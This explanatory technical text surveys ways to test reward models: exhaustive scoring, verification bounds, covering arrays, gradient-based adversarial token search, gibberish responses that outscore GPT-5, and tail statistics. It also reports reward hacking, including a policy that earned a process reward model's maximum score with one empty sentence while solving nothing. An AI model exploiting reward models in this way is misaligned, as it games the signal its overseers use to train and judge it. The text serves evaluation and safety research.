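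Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* to find the most probable translation of each sentence in a standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The usual approximate search had hidden this flaw because it didn't find those translations. An exact search over a reward model's long answers could likewise reveal flaws that approximate search misses.

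But a reward model's score has no such one-way rule, so the score of a beginning doesn't limit the scores of its continuations. The network calculates the score from the hidden state at the last token, and adding a token can raise or lower it. An answer that begins "I hate" may score low, while "I hate to see you upset. How can I help?" scores high.

Some process reward models are an exception. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) scores a chain of reasoning by its lowest-scoring step when testing Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because that model is trained to locate the first error. Each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so adding steps can't raise the minimum. A search for the highest-scoring chain could therefore discard any beginning whose lowest step score is already below the score of the best complete chain found so far. The paper scores Skywork-o1-Open-PRM chains by their last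 step alone, so the scores of earlier steps don't limit the final score.

Even with the minimum rule, the saving may be small. Each step can be any of an enormous number of sentences, and the search can't discard anything while the steps so far score close to the maximum. The rule also doesn't help find the lowest-scoring chain.

### Bounds on a whole region

For ordinary reward models, an upper limit has to come from the network's own calculations. The simplest technique is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it. Suppose a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and each x has a known lower and upper limit. The largest possible y uses the upper limit of each x with a positive weight and the lower limit of each x with a negative weight. The smallest possible y uses the opposite limits. Repeating this for each layer gives a range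 for the final output.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the main weakness with two units. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the interval method puts z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The method's range is too wide because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

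CROWN, a more careful method, keeps every bound as a formula in the original inputs and gives bounds of −2 to 2 here, but it uses more memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some inner layers of networks that recognise handwritten digits, the final bounds were still valid but no longer useful, having moved by 4 to 6 points in one network and 750 to 790 in a deeper one.

If a bound is too loose, the tester can split the region and bound each part separately. Repeated splitting eventually settles the question for many networks, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

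To apply this to two-token answers, a tester could fix the first token and bound the score over all possible second tokens. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so the tester can take the lowest and highest value at each position in the list across the vocabulary. These ranges form a box that contains every token, along with many points that match no token. If the upper limit for the box is below the best score found so far, one calculation has replaced 128,000 scores. If this worked for 99.9% of first tokens, scoring the remaining pairs would take 27 minutes instead of the 19 days needed for all pairs, plus the time to compute the bounds.

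Published results suggest that current bounds are far too loose for such a large region. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and used regions that allowed changes of only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. These regions contain no alternative tokens, and would have to be about 14 to 33 times as wide to reach even the nearest one.

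Within these tiny regions, they certified GPT-2's next token for 45 of 50 inputs against 19 rival tokens, and for 20 of 50 against the whole vocabulary. The calculation that links the layers uses an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of two. Attacks found no counterexample, but this is weaker than a proof for every point in the region.

Other verifiers face similar limits:

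| Work | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax* | artificial attention rows of 4 to 128 tokens | certified 18% of cases at 4 tokens, under 1% at 16 and none from 32 upwards |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* | sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, one word changed slightly | certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could |

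These methods are improving quickly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved one step of the attention calculation exactly, which raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% at one noise level on a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones. But a failure to certify is hard to interpret because, as Liu and colleagues point out, loose bounds often make the calculated range break the rule when no real input does.

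One bound does cover every input of every length. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a normalisation layer fixes the overall size of its output: before the learned scaling, the squares of its d numbers add up to d. Many reward models apply such a layer just before the final weighted sum. Let z_k be the normalised numbers, g_k the learned scales and w_k the final weights. Apart from a constant, the score is Σ w_k g_k z_k, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

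|Σ w_k g_k z_k| ≤ √d × √(Σ (w_k g_k)²).

For example, if d is 4,096 and the second root is 0.5, the limit is 64 × 0.5 = 32, so the scores of any two inputs can differ by at most 64 points, whatever their length. A tester can quickly calculate this limit from the weights. It is probably very loose, because it ignores everything the earlier layers do, but it rules out unlimited scores.

### Exact answers for one attention head

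Part of the looseness comes from drawing a box around the tokens, when a real input can only use tokens from a list. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that lists can make the problem easier. For a single attention head, one can find the exact highest output over all combinations of listed tokens without trying the combinations.

The head's output in a chosen direction is a weighted average, in which a token with attention weight a and value h adds a × h to the numerator and a to the denominator. To find out whether the average can exceed some number λ, a tester gives each token a × (h − λ) points, picks the token with the most points in each position and checks whether the total is positive. Suppose the first position can hold A (weight 1, value 4) or B (weight 3, value 3), and the second can hold C (weight 1, value 0) or D (weight 2, value 1). With λ = 2,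 A gets 2 points, B gets 3, and C and D each get −2. The best total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the average can exceed 2.

With λ = 2.1, the best choices are B with 2.7 points and C with −2.1. Their total is positive, so the average can exceed 2.1. With λ = 2.3, the best choices are still B, now with 2.1, and C, with −2.3. Their total is negative, so the average can't exceed 2.3. Narrowing the range between these two values of λ gives 2.25, the average for B and C and the highest of the four combinations.

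The choice at each position doesn't depend on the others, so the work grows with the sum of the list lengths instead of their product. Ten positions with 128,000 candidates each allow about 10^51 sequences, but one test of λ needs only 1.28 million terms. This assumes that the token at the position where the head gathers information is fixed. If it varies too, the tester repeats the calculation for each candidate token at that position.

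The last token in a reward model's input is usually a fixed closing token from the template, so the method could find the exact limits of each first-layer head at that position. But it doesn't extend to the final score. Different heads may reach their highest outputs on different sequences, so adding their limits can again combine worst cases that no single sequence produces. From the second layer on, the numbers at each position also depend on all the earlier tokens, so a short list can no longer describe them.

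Ataei also proves that the problem becomes NP-hard when the tokens vary within boxes and the gathering position varies too. For that case the paper offers an approximate bound, which was typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's on GPT-2's attention heads when the inputs changed slightly. The bound could make future verifiers of whole networks more precise, but so far it covers only one head at a time.

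### Testing every pair of options

If none of these methods works, a tester can make a weaker claim. A template with ten slots and four options for each, such as four greetings, four tones and four closing sentences, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of options for any t slots appears at least once. With t = 2, every pair of options from different slots appears together in some test.

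Any two slots have 16 pairs of options, so at least 16 tests are necessary. An array with 28 tests is easy to build. A standard design covers all pairs for five slots in 16 tests. Repeating its five columns for the other five slots covers every pair except those in which a slot and its copy have different options. Twelve more tests cover these, one for each ordered pair of different options, with the first option in all five original slots and the second in all five copies. Computer searches have found slightly smaller arrays.

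If all 28 answers score below a reference answer, the tester has proved that no pair of options guarantees a higher score than the reference regardless of the other slots. This claim covers the whole template, but it is weak because some of the 1,048,548 untested answers may still score above the reference.

The first gap is in combinations of three options, because any three slots have 64 combinations and 28 tests can include at most 28 of them. An array of strength 3 covers all 64, but it needs at least 64 tests and can still miss effects that depend on four options.

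Software testers often accept such gaps because one or two particular settings are enough to trigger many bugs. Extreme rewards may instead depend on many settings at once. Suppose one option in each of the ten slots adds half a point and the others add nothing. The best answer gains 5 points, but tests gain only about 1.25 on average, and the 28 tests are unlikely to include the one combination in a million that has all ten good options.

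If the slots added up like this, a tester could calculate every score exactly from 31 tests, one for a starting answer and one for each of the 30 ways to change a single option. A tester can check this assumption on more answers but can't prove it without scoring every answer. Reward models combine tokens in complicated ways, so the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

Tests in a covering array usually differ in many slots at once, so comparing two of them doesn't isolate the effect of swapping one option, such as a name, for another. In the newsletter template with five slots and 7.5 million answers, a tester can leave out the 40 names and build an array for the other four slots, which have 12, 25, 25 and 25 options. The smallest array that covers every pair of options from different slots has 625 tests. Running each test with all 40 names takes 25,000 scores and gives the exact largest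 gap between names in each of the 625 settings.

Any gap above the agreed limit is a counterexample to the claim that names don't matter. If no gap exceeds the limit, the tests establish the claim only for those 625 settings. They could still miss a bias that appears only with one particular combination of frame, occupation and fourth-slot option, because they include at most one in twelve of those combinations.

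## Searching for the highest- and lowest-scoring sequences

A tester who can't score every answer of a given length can still search for answers with extreme scores. The search starts from a sequence of tokens and changes it step by step to raise or lower the score. This requires scoring far fewer answers than a complete run, but the search may miss answers with more extreme scores.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

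Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, improves a sequence by swapping one token at a time. For a reward model, the prompt stays fixed and only the response changes. A three-token response has about 768,000 possible swaps with Gemma 2's vocabulary. Scoring them all in each round would be slow, so GCG uses the network's gradient to estimate which ones are worth scoring.

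Each token v enters the network as a list of numbers, E_v. For one position in the response, let ∇r be the list of slopes that show how fast the score changes as each number in the current token's list changes. Replacing the current token with v should then change the score by about

(E_v − E_current) · ∇r,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. One forward and one backward pass through the network give ∇r for every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives the estimates for the whole vocabulary.

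A round of the search has five steps:

1. Compute ∇r at each position of the current sequence.
2. Shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates at each position.
3. Build a batch of candidates by choosing a position and one of its shortlisted tokens at random, so that each candidate differs from the current sequence by one swap.
4. Score every candidate exactly with the reward model.
5. Make the best candidate the new current sequence and start again.

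To look for low scores, the tester reverses the sign of the estimates and keeps the lowest-scoring candidate. The search never changes the number of tokens, so the tester must run a separate search for each answer length.

The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line between the two tokens' lists of numbers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, argue that this is unrealistic because tokens usually lie too far apart. They add a penalty for distance, which for a search that maximises reward gives

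(E_v − E_current) · ∇r − w × ‖E_v − E_current‖,

where the double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the current token is at (1, 1) and ∇r is (0.8, 0.4). Token A at (2, 1) has an estimated gain of 0.8, and token B at (4, 5) has one of 4.0. But A is only 1 unit away and B is 5, so with w = 1 the adjusted values are −0.2 and −1.0, and A now ranks higher.

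Exact scoring in step 4 identifies tokens whose estimates are too high, but it can't recover a token whose estimate is so low that it never reaches the shortlist.

### A target score and a record of past sequences

Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to reward models for their 2025 study. GCG software minimises a loss, so they used the squared error between the reward and a target value T:

loss = (r(x, y) − T)².

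The gradient of this loss is 2(r − T)∇r. While the reward is below T, reducing the loss raises the reward. The factor 2(r − T) is the same for every token, so it affects their order on a shortlist only if there is also a distance penalty. T has to lie beyond any score the search might reach. If T were 5, an answer scoring 9 would have a loss of 16 and an answer scoring 4 a loss of 1, so the search would keep the lower-scoring answer. A search for low scores needs a T far below the reachable range.

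They also adopted the changes from *Faster-GCG*, one of which prevents loops. The original method excludes the current sequence from the candidates, so step 5 can move to a lower score. Once a search reaches a sequence better than all its neighbours, it must move to a worse one. It may move back in the next round, and can repeat this until the rounds run out. Li and colleagues record every sequence they have scored and skip any that comes up again. They also take candidates in order of their estimates instead of drawing them at random.

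Christian and colleagues found these changes especially important for answers of two to five tokens. This may be because the search is more likely to draw the swap that undoes its previous step when the answer is short. With 256 tokens on each shortlist, a two-token answer has 512 candidate swaps, and 512 random draws with replacement have a 63% chance of including any particular one. For a 19-token answer, which has 4,864 candidate swaps, the chance falls to 10%.

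The code for these searches is public. An example in *nanoGCG*, by thompsonj, runs 1,000 rounds with 512 candidates each and shortlists of 256 tokens. It computes 512,000 exact scores to search a space of more than 10^102 possible 19-token answers.

### Two-token and three-token answers

Christian and colleagues ran the search on GRM-Gemma2-2B, the smallest model in their study, with the same "greatest thing ever" prompt as in the complete runs.

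| Answer length | Highest score | Lowest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 4.562 | −9.625 | complete run |
| 2 tokens | 9.047 | −11.164 | search |
| 3 tokens | 9.445 | −12.586 | search |

The complete run proves that no single token scores above 4.562 in that setup, but a two-token answer scored nearly twice as high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer the two-token answer to "LOVE", the highest-scoring single token, about 99% of the time. One-token maximums and minimums therefore don't limit the scores of longer answers.

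The example code loads the reward model in float16, whereas the single-token scores are consistent with bfloat16. This difference in format can't explain a gap of 4.5 points.

The highest-scoring three-token answer is "LIFE." with two asterisks in front, and the highest-scoring two-token answer is "LOVE" with asterisks on both sides. Chatbots commonly use double asterisks to mark bold text, so the reward model may have learned to associate them with good answers. Christian and colleagues did not test this, but a tester could start by scoring each word with and without its asterisks and full stop.

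The two-token answer looks more like three tokens as printed, but Christian and colleagues warn that some printed strings may not match the token IDs exactly. The comparison with single tokens holds whether the answer has two tokens or three.

The lowest-scoring answers consist mostly of code fragments. For both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt, the lowest-scoring two-token answer combines a code fragment with the word "Jews". This is consistent with the model's low single-token scores for the names of many groups.

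Christian and colleagues also observe that the top scores for the "worst thing ever" prompt are lower than those for the other two prompts. Among three-token answers, the highest scores the search found were 4.555 for "worst", 8.297 for "best" and 9.445 for "greatest". Subtracting the lowest score from the highest removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores and gives ranges of 17.1, 20.7 and 22.0 points. The range is still narrowest for "worst", but each figure is a lower limit on the true range, and the search may have worked less well on that prompt.

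### Results that depend on the starting sequence

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues dropped "in one word" from the prompt and tried several starting strings. When they asked for the best thing ever, a search that started from a row of x's reached 9.680, and one that started from a statement that there is no objectively best thing reached 9.336. Both strings are in the example code, which requires all starting strings to have the same number of tokens, so the two searches cover the same set of sequences. The second search therefore missed the maximum by at least 0.34 points, and the first may have missed it too.

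The starting point can affect the result far more than this. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) extended GCG to find fairly natural text that strongly activates a chosen unit inside a language model. They ran the search 60 times on one unit that responds to phrases such as "for example", each time from a different random sequence of 12 tokens. The runs' highest activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

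A single run of the search could have given a maximum of 2.4, less than a quarter of the best run's maximum. Thompson and colleagues write that both GCG and their own method often get stuck, even though theirs partly restarts every 30 rounds. Their target was a single unit rather than a reward score, so the spread across runs could be smaller or larger for a reward model.

### A witness and a one-sided bound

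Let M be the highest score in the input domain and B the highest score that a search has found. The search proves that

M ≥ B

and nothing more. The sequence that scored B is a witness, which anyone with the same model and setup can check by scoring it once. They don't need to know how the search worked or trust the people who ran it. A search for low scores similarly proves that the minimum is no higher than the lowest score found.

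An upper limit on M has to come from another method, such as the bound calculated from the final layer's weights, and that limit may be tens of points above B.

A witness must also belong to the domain the claim covers. By default, *nanoGCG* discards any candidate whose tokens change when it converts them to text and tokenizes that text again. The search may therefore miss higher scores if the claim covers every sequence of token IDs.

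### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes a search that, unlike GCG, uses only the reward model's scores and doesn't need its gradients. A language model writes responses, a fixed table replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The replacement turns ordinary sentences into nonsense, so the search covers text that a language model would almost never write by itself.

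The researchers used two kinds of mapping table. One maps each token ID from one model family to the token with the same ID in the other family's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffles a single vocabulary. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, then tested eight responses to each of 100 other prompts. The results table gives the average scores from two reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

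| Responses | Llama-3.1-8B version | Qwen3-8B version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Search, IDs read in another vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Search, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Every average in a column covers the same 100 prompts, so the free constants don't affect the comparison. With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, scored all 800 responses above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The Qwen-based model did so for 743 of them. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and one high-scoring response to it consisted of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages.

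None of the 800 random sequences scored higher than the GPT-5 answers on the Llama-based model. A tester who tried only random gibberish could have concluded that this reward model handles nonsense well. Applying the shuffled table without any training didn't produce high scores either (the average was −18.15), so the high scores came from the search.

The scores also depended on length. When the researchers cut responses from the first kind of search short, the average score for the Llama-based model stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers at every length tested up to 1,792 tokens. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and rose above 30 at the full 2,048.

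These results prove that the reward models give very high scores to some meaningless text, but they don't show how often ordinary training would lead a language model to write it. The researchers replaced the model's tokens before scoring and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and both choices made such text easier to reach.

### A reward model that seemed to resist

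*Reward Under Attack* applied a search to process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution. The researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and looked for one set of extra tokens that would raise the solutions' average score. Scores run from 0 to 1. They placed the tokens after the solution for the two Skywork models, and between the question and the solution for the Qwen model, which locates the first wrong step.

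| Reward model | No extra tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

For the smallest model, a sequence of 100 tokens made flawed solutions look almost certain to succeed. It also raised the average score of eight solutions to the following year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924.

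The paper concludes that the Qwen model "resists optimization entirely" and suggests that the model's scoring rule is the reason. A solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so tokens that help one step may hurt another. That could be right, but a weak search would explain the results at least as well. The search was meant to raise the score, but the best single token it found nearly halved it. In the same study, harmless changes such as rewording or adding filler lowered this model's scores by only 0.01 on average. A harmless token, perhaps a line break, would probably have left the score close to its starting value of 0.658, but the search didn't find one.

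The search method is another reason for doubt. Instead of GCG, the researchers used a Gumbel-Softmax search, which lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjusts the weights using gradients, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. A mixture can score well even when none of the real tokens in it does. According to Thompson and colleagues, earlier searches of this kind failed on the language model BERT and had moderate success on smaller models. *ContextBench* (2025) likewise reports that such methods have had partial success, limited to smaller language models.

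In *Reward Under Attack*, the search worked well on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and poorly on both 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers suggest that a larger model may be harder to exploit, but it may only be harder to search with this method. They also list a single random seed for these runs, so we can't tell how much the results would change with a different seed.

A complete run could settle the one-token case. The Qwen model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so testing each one with all eight solutions requires about 1.2 million scores. The network has to process each solution again for every inserted token. If each solution has 1,000 tokens, the run would take about 15 hours on a GPU that performs 320 trillion operations a second. A token that scored well above 0.355 would show that the search was weak. Otherwise, the run would support the model's reported robustness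 to one-token insertions, but it would not test insertions of 50 or 100 tokens.

A different search in the same paper shows that the Qwen model is not robust in general. The researchers used the reward model's scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, the language model received the maximum score of 1.0 by writing only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, but the language model's accuracy on the problems was 0%. This result is consistent with the one for inserted tokens, because that search tested additions to a flawed solution and this one tested complete answers. However, a developer who relied only on the first search would have missed this failure.

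### Testing the search on known answers

A tester can check how reliable a search is by running it where the right answer is known, and the complete single-token rankings make this easy. A search of one-token answers on GRM-Gemma2-2B should return "LOVE" at 4.562 as the highest-scoring token and one of the three tokens at −9.625 as the lowest, apart from rounding. If the search often fails, the gradient estimates are probably keeping the best tokens off the shortlist. The tester can check this by seeing where the estimates rank "LOVE" from different starting tokens.

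Success on one-token answers is only weak evidence that the search will work on longer ones. A single swap can turn any one-token answer into any other, so the search can't get stuck because two tokens work well only together.

A harder test uses a small vocabulary and more positions. With 1,000 tokens there are a million two-token answers. A machine that scores 10,000 answers a second can rank them all in 100 seconds. With 200 tokens there are eight million three-token answers, which take the same machine about 13 minutes. The tester then restricts the search to the same tokens, runs it from 100 random starts and counts how often it finds the true maximum.

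If the search succeeds in 30 of the 100 runs, the chance that ten new runs on this domain would all miss the maximum is about 0.7^10, or 3%. That figure may not hold for the full vocabulary or for longer answers, where the search can get stuck in many more places. But if the search fails on the small domain, a tester has little reason to trust it on a large one.

Scoring all 65.5 billion two-token answers would check the published maximum of 9.047. GRM-Gemma2-2B has about a quarter as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model assumed in the earlier estimates, so the run would take one machine about 19 days, or a thousand machines 27 minutes. It would show whether the search found the highest-scoring pair and, if not, how many pairs score higher.

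### Scoring every single-token replacement

When scoring every possible answer is infeasible, a tester can still score every answer that differs by one token from the best one found. An answer of L tokens from a vocabulary of size v has about L × v such variants. For three Gemma tokens this is 3 × 256,000 = 768,000, which takes 77 seconds at 10,000 scores a second. If none of them scores higher, the check proves that the answer is a one-swap optimum, meaning that no single-token replacement raises its score.

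GCG alone doesn't provide that certificate because it scores only shortlisted tokens, so the answer that scored 9.445 might not be a one-swap optimum. If a replacement scores higher, the tester can move to the best one and repeat the check. The score rises each time and the number of sequences is finite, so the process must end at a one-swap optimum. Because of rounding noise, a replacement that scores slightly lower could score higher in another setup.

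A one-swap optimum can still be far from the best answer. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "good", "ice" and "cream", and suppose a reward model gives these scores to two-token answers about someone's favourite food:

| First token | then "good" | then "ice" | then "cream" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "ice" | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| "cream" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sequence "good good" scores 3. Changing one token gives "good ice", "good cream", "ice good" or "cream good", each of which scores 1, so "good good" is a one-swap optimum. But "ice cream" scores 6. To reach it from "good good", a search has to change both tokens at once or accept a lower score on the way.

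Suppose a search always moves to the best single replacement and stops when none is better. It reaches "ice cream" from five of the nine possible starts and stops at "good good" from the other four. With three random starts, the chance of missing "ice cream" every time is (4/9)³, or about 9%. Better gradient estimates wouldn't help, because this search already uses the exact score of every replacement.

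In the real three-token case, the certificate covers 768,000 of about 17 quadrillion sequences, or one in 22 billion. Checking every way to replace two of the three tokens would catch traps like "good good", but it requires about 197 billion scores, or 228 days on one machine. A faster version tries only 1,000 promising tokens at each position, which reduces the search to three million double replacements and five minutes. If none of these scores higher, the tester has ruled out improvements only from pairs of tokens on those lists.

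## Estimating how common extreme scores are by sampling

A search can find an answer with an extreme score, but it doesn't show how common such answers are. A random sample can give a statistical upper bound on how common they are, even if it contains none.

### The bound from a clean sample

Call an answer a failure if it scores above some threshold, such as the score of a reference answer. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn answer fails. The chance that n independent draws contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean sample would be very unlikely, so a tester can rule out every p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value satisfies

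(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. The tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than this limit. The 95% refers to the method, which produces a limit below the true p in at most 5% of samples, whatever p is.

For a clean sample of 30,000 answers, the limit is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000. The number of failures this allows depends on the size of the domain. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and every sequence equally likely, the figures are:

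| Answer length | Sequences in the domain | Failures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 12 |
| 2 tokens | 16.4 billion | 1.6 million |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10^15 | 210 billion |

The limit on the share is the same in every row, so sampling remains practical when a complete run isn't. For single tokens, a complete run takes seconds and counts every failure.

With 95% confidence, at most one answer in 10,000 in the domain scores higher than the best of 30,000 random draws. This is wrong only if every draw misses the top 0.01% of answers, which has a 5% chance.

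The tester must fix the sample size n in advance and report the first sample, whether or not it contains failures. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, each sample of 30,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures, and a tester who keeps drawing new samples has a better than even chance of getting one with no failures within 14 attempts.

The formula also depends on the type of interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For a clean sample, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

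A tester who has found some failing answers and knows each one's probability under the sampling distribution can get a better lower limit on p by adding those probabilities. This limit is certain, however the tester found the answers, but it may be tiny. When all three-token answers are equally likely, a thousand known failures give a limit of only 5 × 10^−13.

### A claim about one distribution

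The limit holds only for the distribution that produced the sample. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, researchers sampled one language model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Optimisation changes the distribution much more. For the Llama-based reward model in the gibberish study, none of the 800 random sequences failed, which limits their failure rate to about 0.4%. Yet all 800 responses from the shuffled-vocabulary search outscored GPT-5's answers.

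A sample with no extreme scores also doesn't put an upper limit on the maximum score. If exactly one three-token answer scored 1,000 and all the others scored below 5, a sample of 30,000 answers would have about one chance in 70 billion of including the high-scoring one.

### Light and heavy tails

How much a few extreme answers matter in training depends on how quickly answers become rarer as the score rises. Let F(s) be the probability that a random answer scores above s. The distribution has a heavy upper tail if F(s) falls more slowly than every exponential curve, which means that

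e^(ts) × F(s) → ∞ as s → ∞, for every t > 0.

Otherwise, the tail is light. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a distribution with F(s) = 1/s³ has a heavy one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what this means for the KL penalty on drift from the starting model. Suppose training moves a small probability α onto answers that score above s. The KL divergence is then roughly α × ln(α / F(s)). With α = 1/s, the average reward rises by about 1 or more however high s is, but the cost depends on the tail:

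| s | α | KL divergence if F(s) = 1/s³ | KL divergence if F(s) = e^(−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy tail allows an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, because the gain can come from very rare answers with extremely high rewards. The resulting language model behaves almost exactly as before, so its answers are no better on average. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

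They also prove that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the reward is quality plus an error independent of it, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling answers, and stronger optimisation eventually selects those.

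Scores on a finite domain can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because F(s), and therefore e^(ts) × F(s), is zero above the highest score M. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over the range it covers. The effect on training depends on how high the scores go and how rare the highest ones are.

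In the complete single-token rankings, GRM-Gemma2-2B's highest-scoring token is 7 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, a score that high has a probability of about one in a trillion, so a sample of 256,000 tokens would almost certainly not include one. In an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, about 86 of the 256,000 tokens would score that high. The maximum is therefore too extreme for a normal distribution but doesn't require a heavy tail.

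### An early measurement on Starling 7B

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens.

They then plotted the sorted scores against the values that normal and exponential distributions would predict. If the tail is heavy, the curve on the exponential plot keeps getting steeper. They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the largest values spread out on a logarithmic scale. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should settle on a constant as the number of values included changes.

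The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama-written text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier was weak evidence of a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama-written text because a chatbot is a more realistic starting point for training than a generator of random tokens.

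These samples cover only part of the tail. Restricting a language model to the top fraction q of its answers gives a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the original model, so the best single answer in 16,000 corresponds to a divergence of about 9.7. Training that moves the model further than this can produce answers too rare to appear in the sample, and a curve that looks normal up to that point may not continue that way.

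To look for higher scores, the researchers ran a faster variant of greedy coordinate gradient on Starling. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with a base reward of 0.3329 for Llama's own text. The probability of Llama writing that sequence is about 10^−582. A language model that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019 (the paper gives 0.02571, apparently an arithmetic error). Selecting Llama's own best answers would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

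This suggests that the sequence isn't a good target for a training algorithm, but it doesn't prove that Starling's reward distribution has a light tail. The search may have missed higher scores, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. It also optimized only for reward, so it could have missed sequences with a slightly lower reward that Llama is far more likely to write.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with a reward that deliberately included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Despite a KL penalty, the reward eventually exceeded a billion and the model's text filled up with "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this.

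### Events too rare to sample

A tester needs three billion draws without a failure to show that fewer than one answer in a billion fails. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation.

The experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or tokens from Python code. The task was to estimate how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely output. Reference probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion), and the 256 chosen target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 2^16 (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce a target token even once.

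Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Each draw x in which the event occurs counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is the probability of x under the original distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the new one. Suppose an answer fails only if it has token A in the first position and token B in the second, each with a probability of 1/1,000. The true failure rate is one in a million. If the new distribution chooses each of these tokens half the time, a quarter of the draws fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The average over all draws is 0.25 × 0.000004, which is again one in a million.

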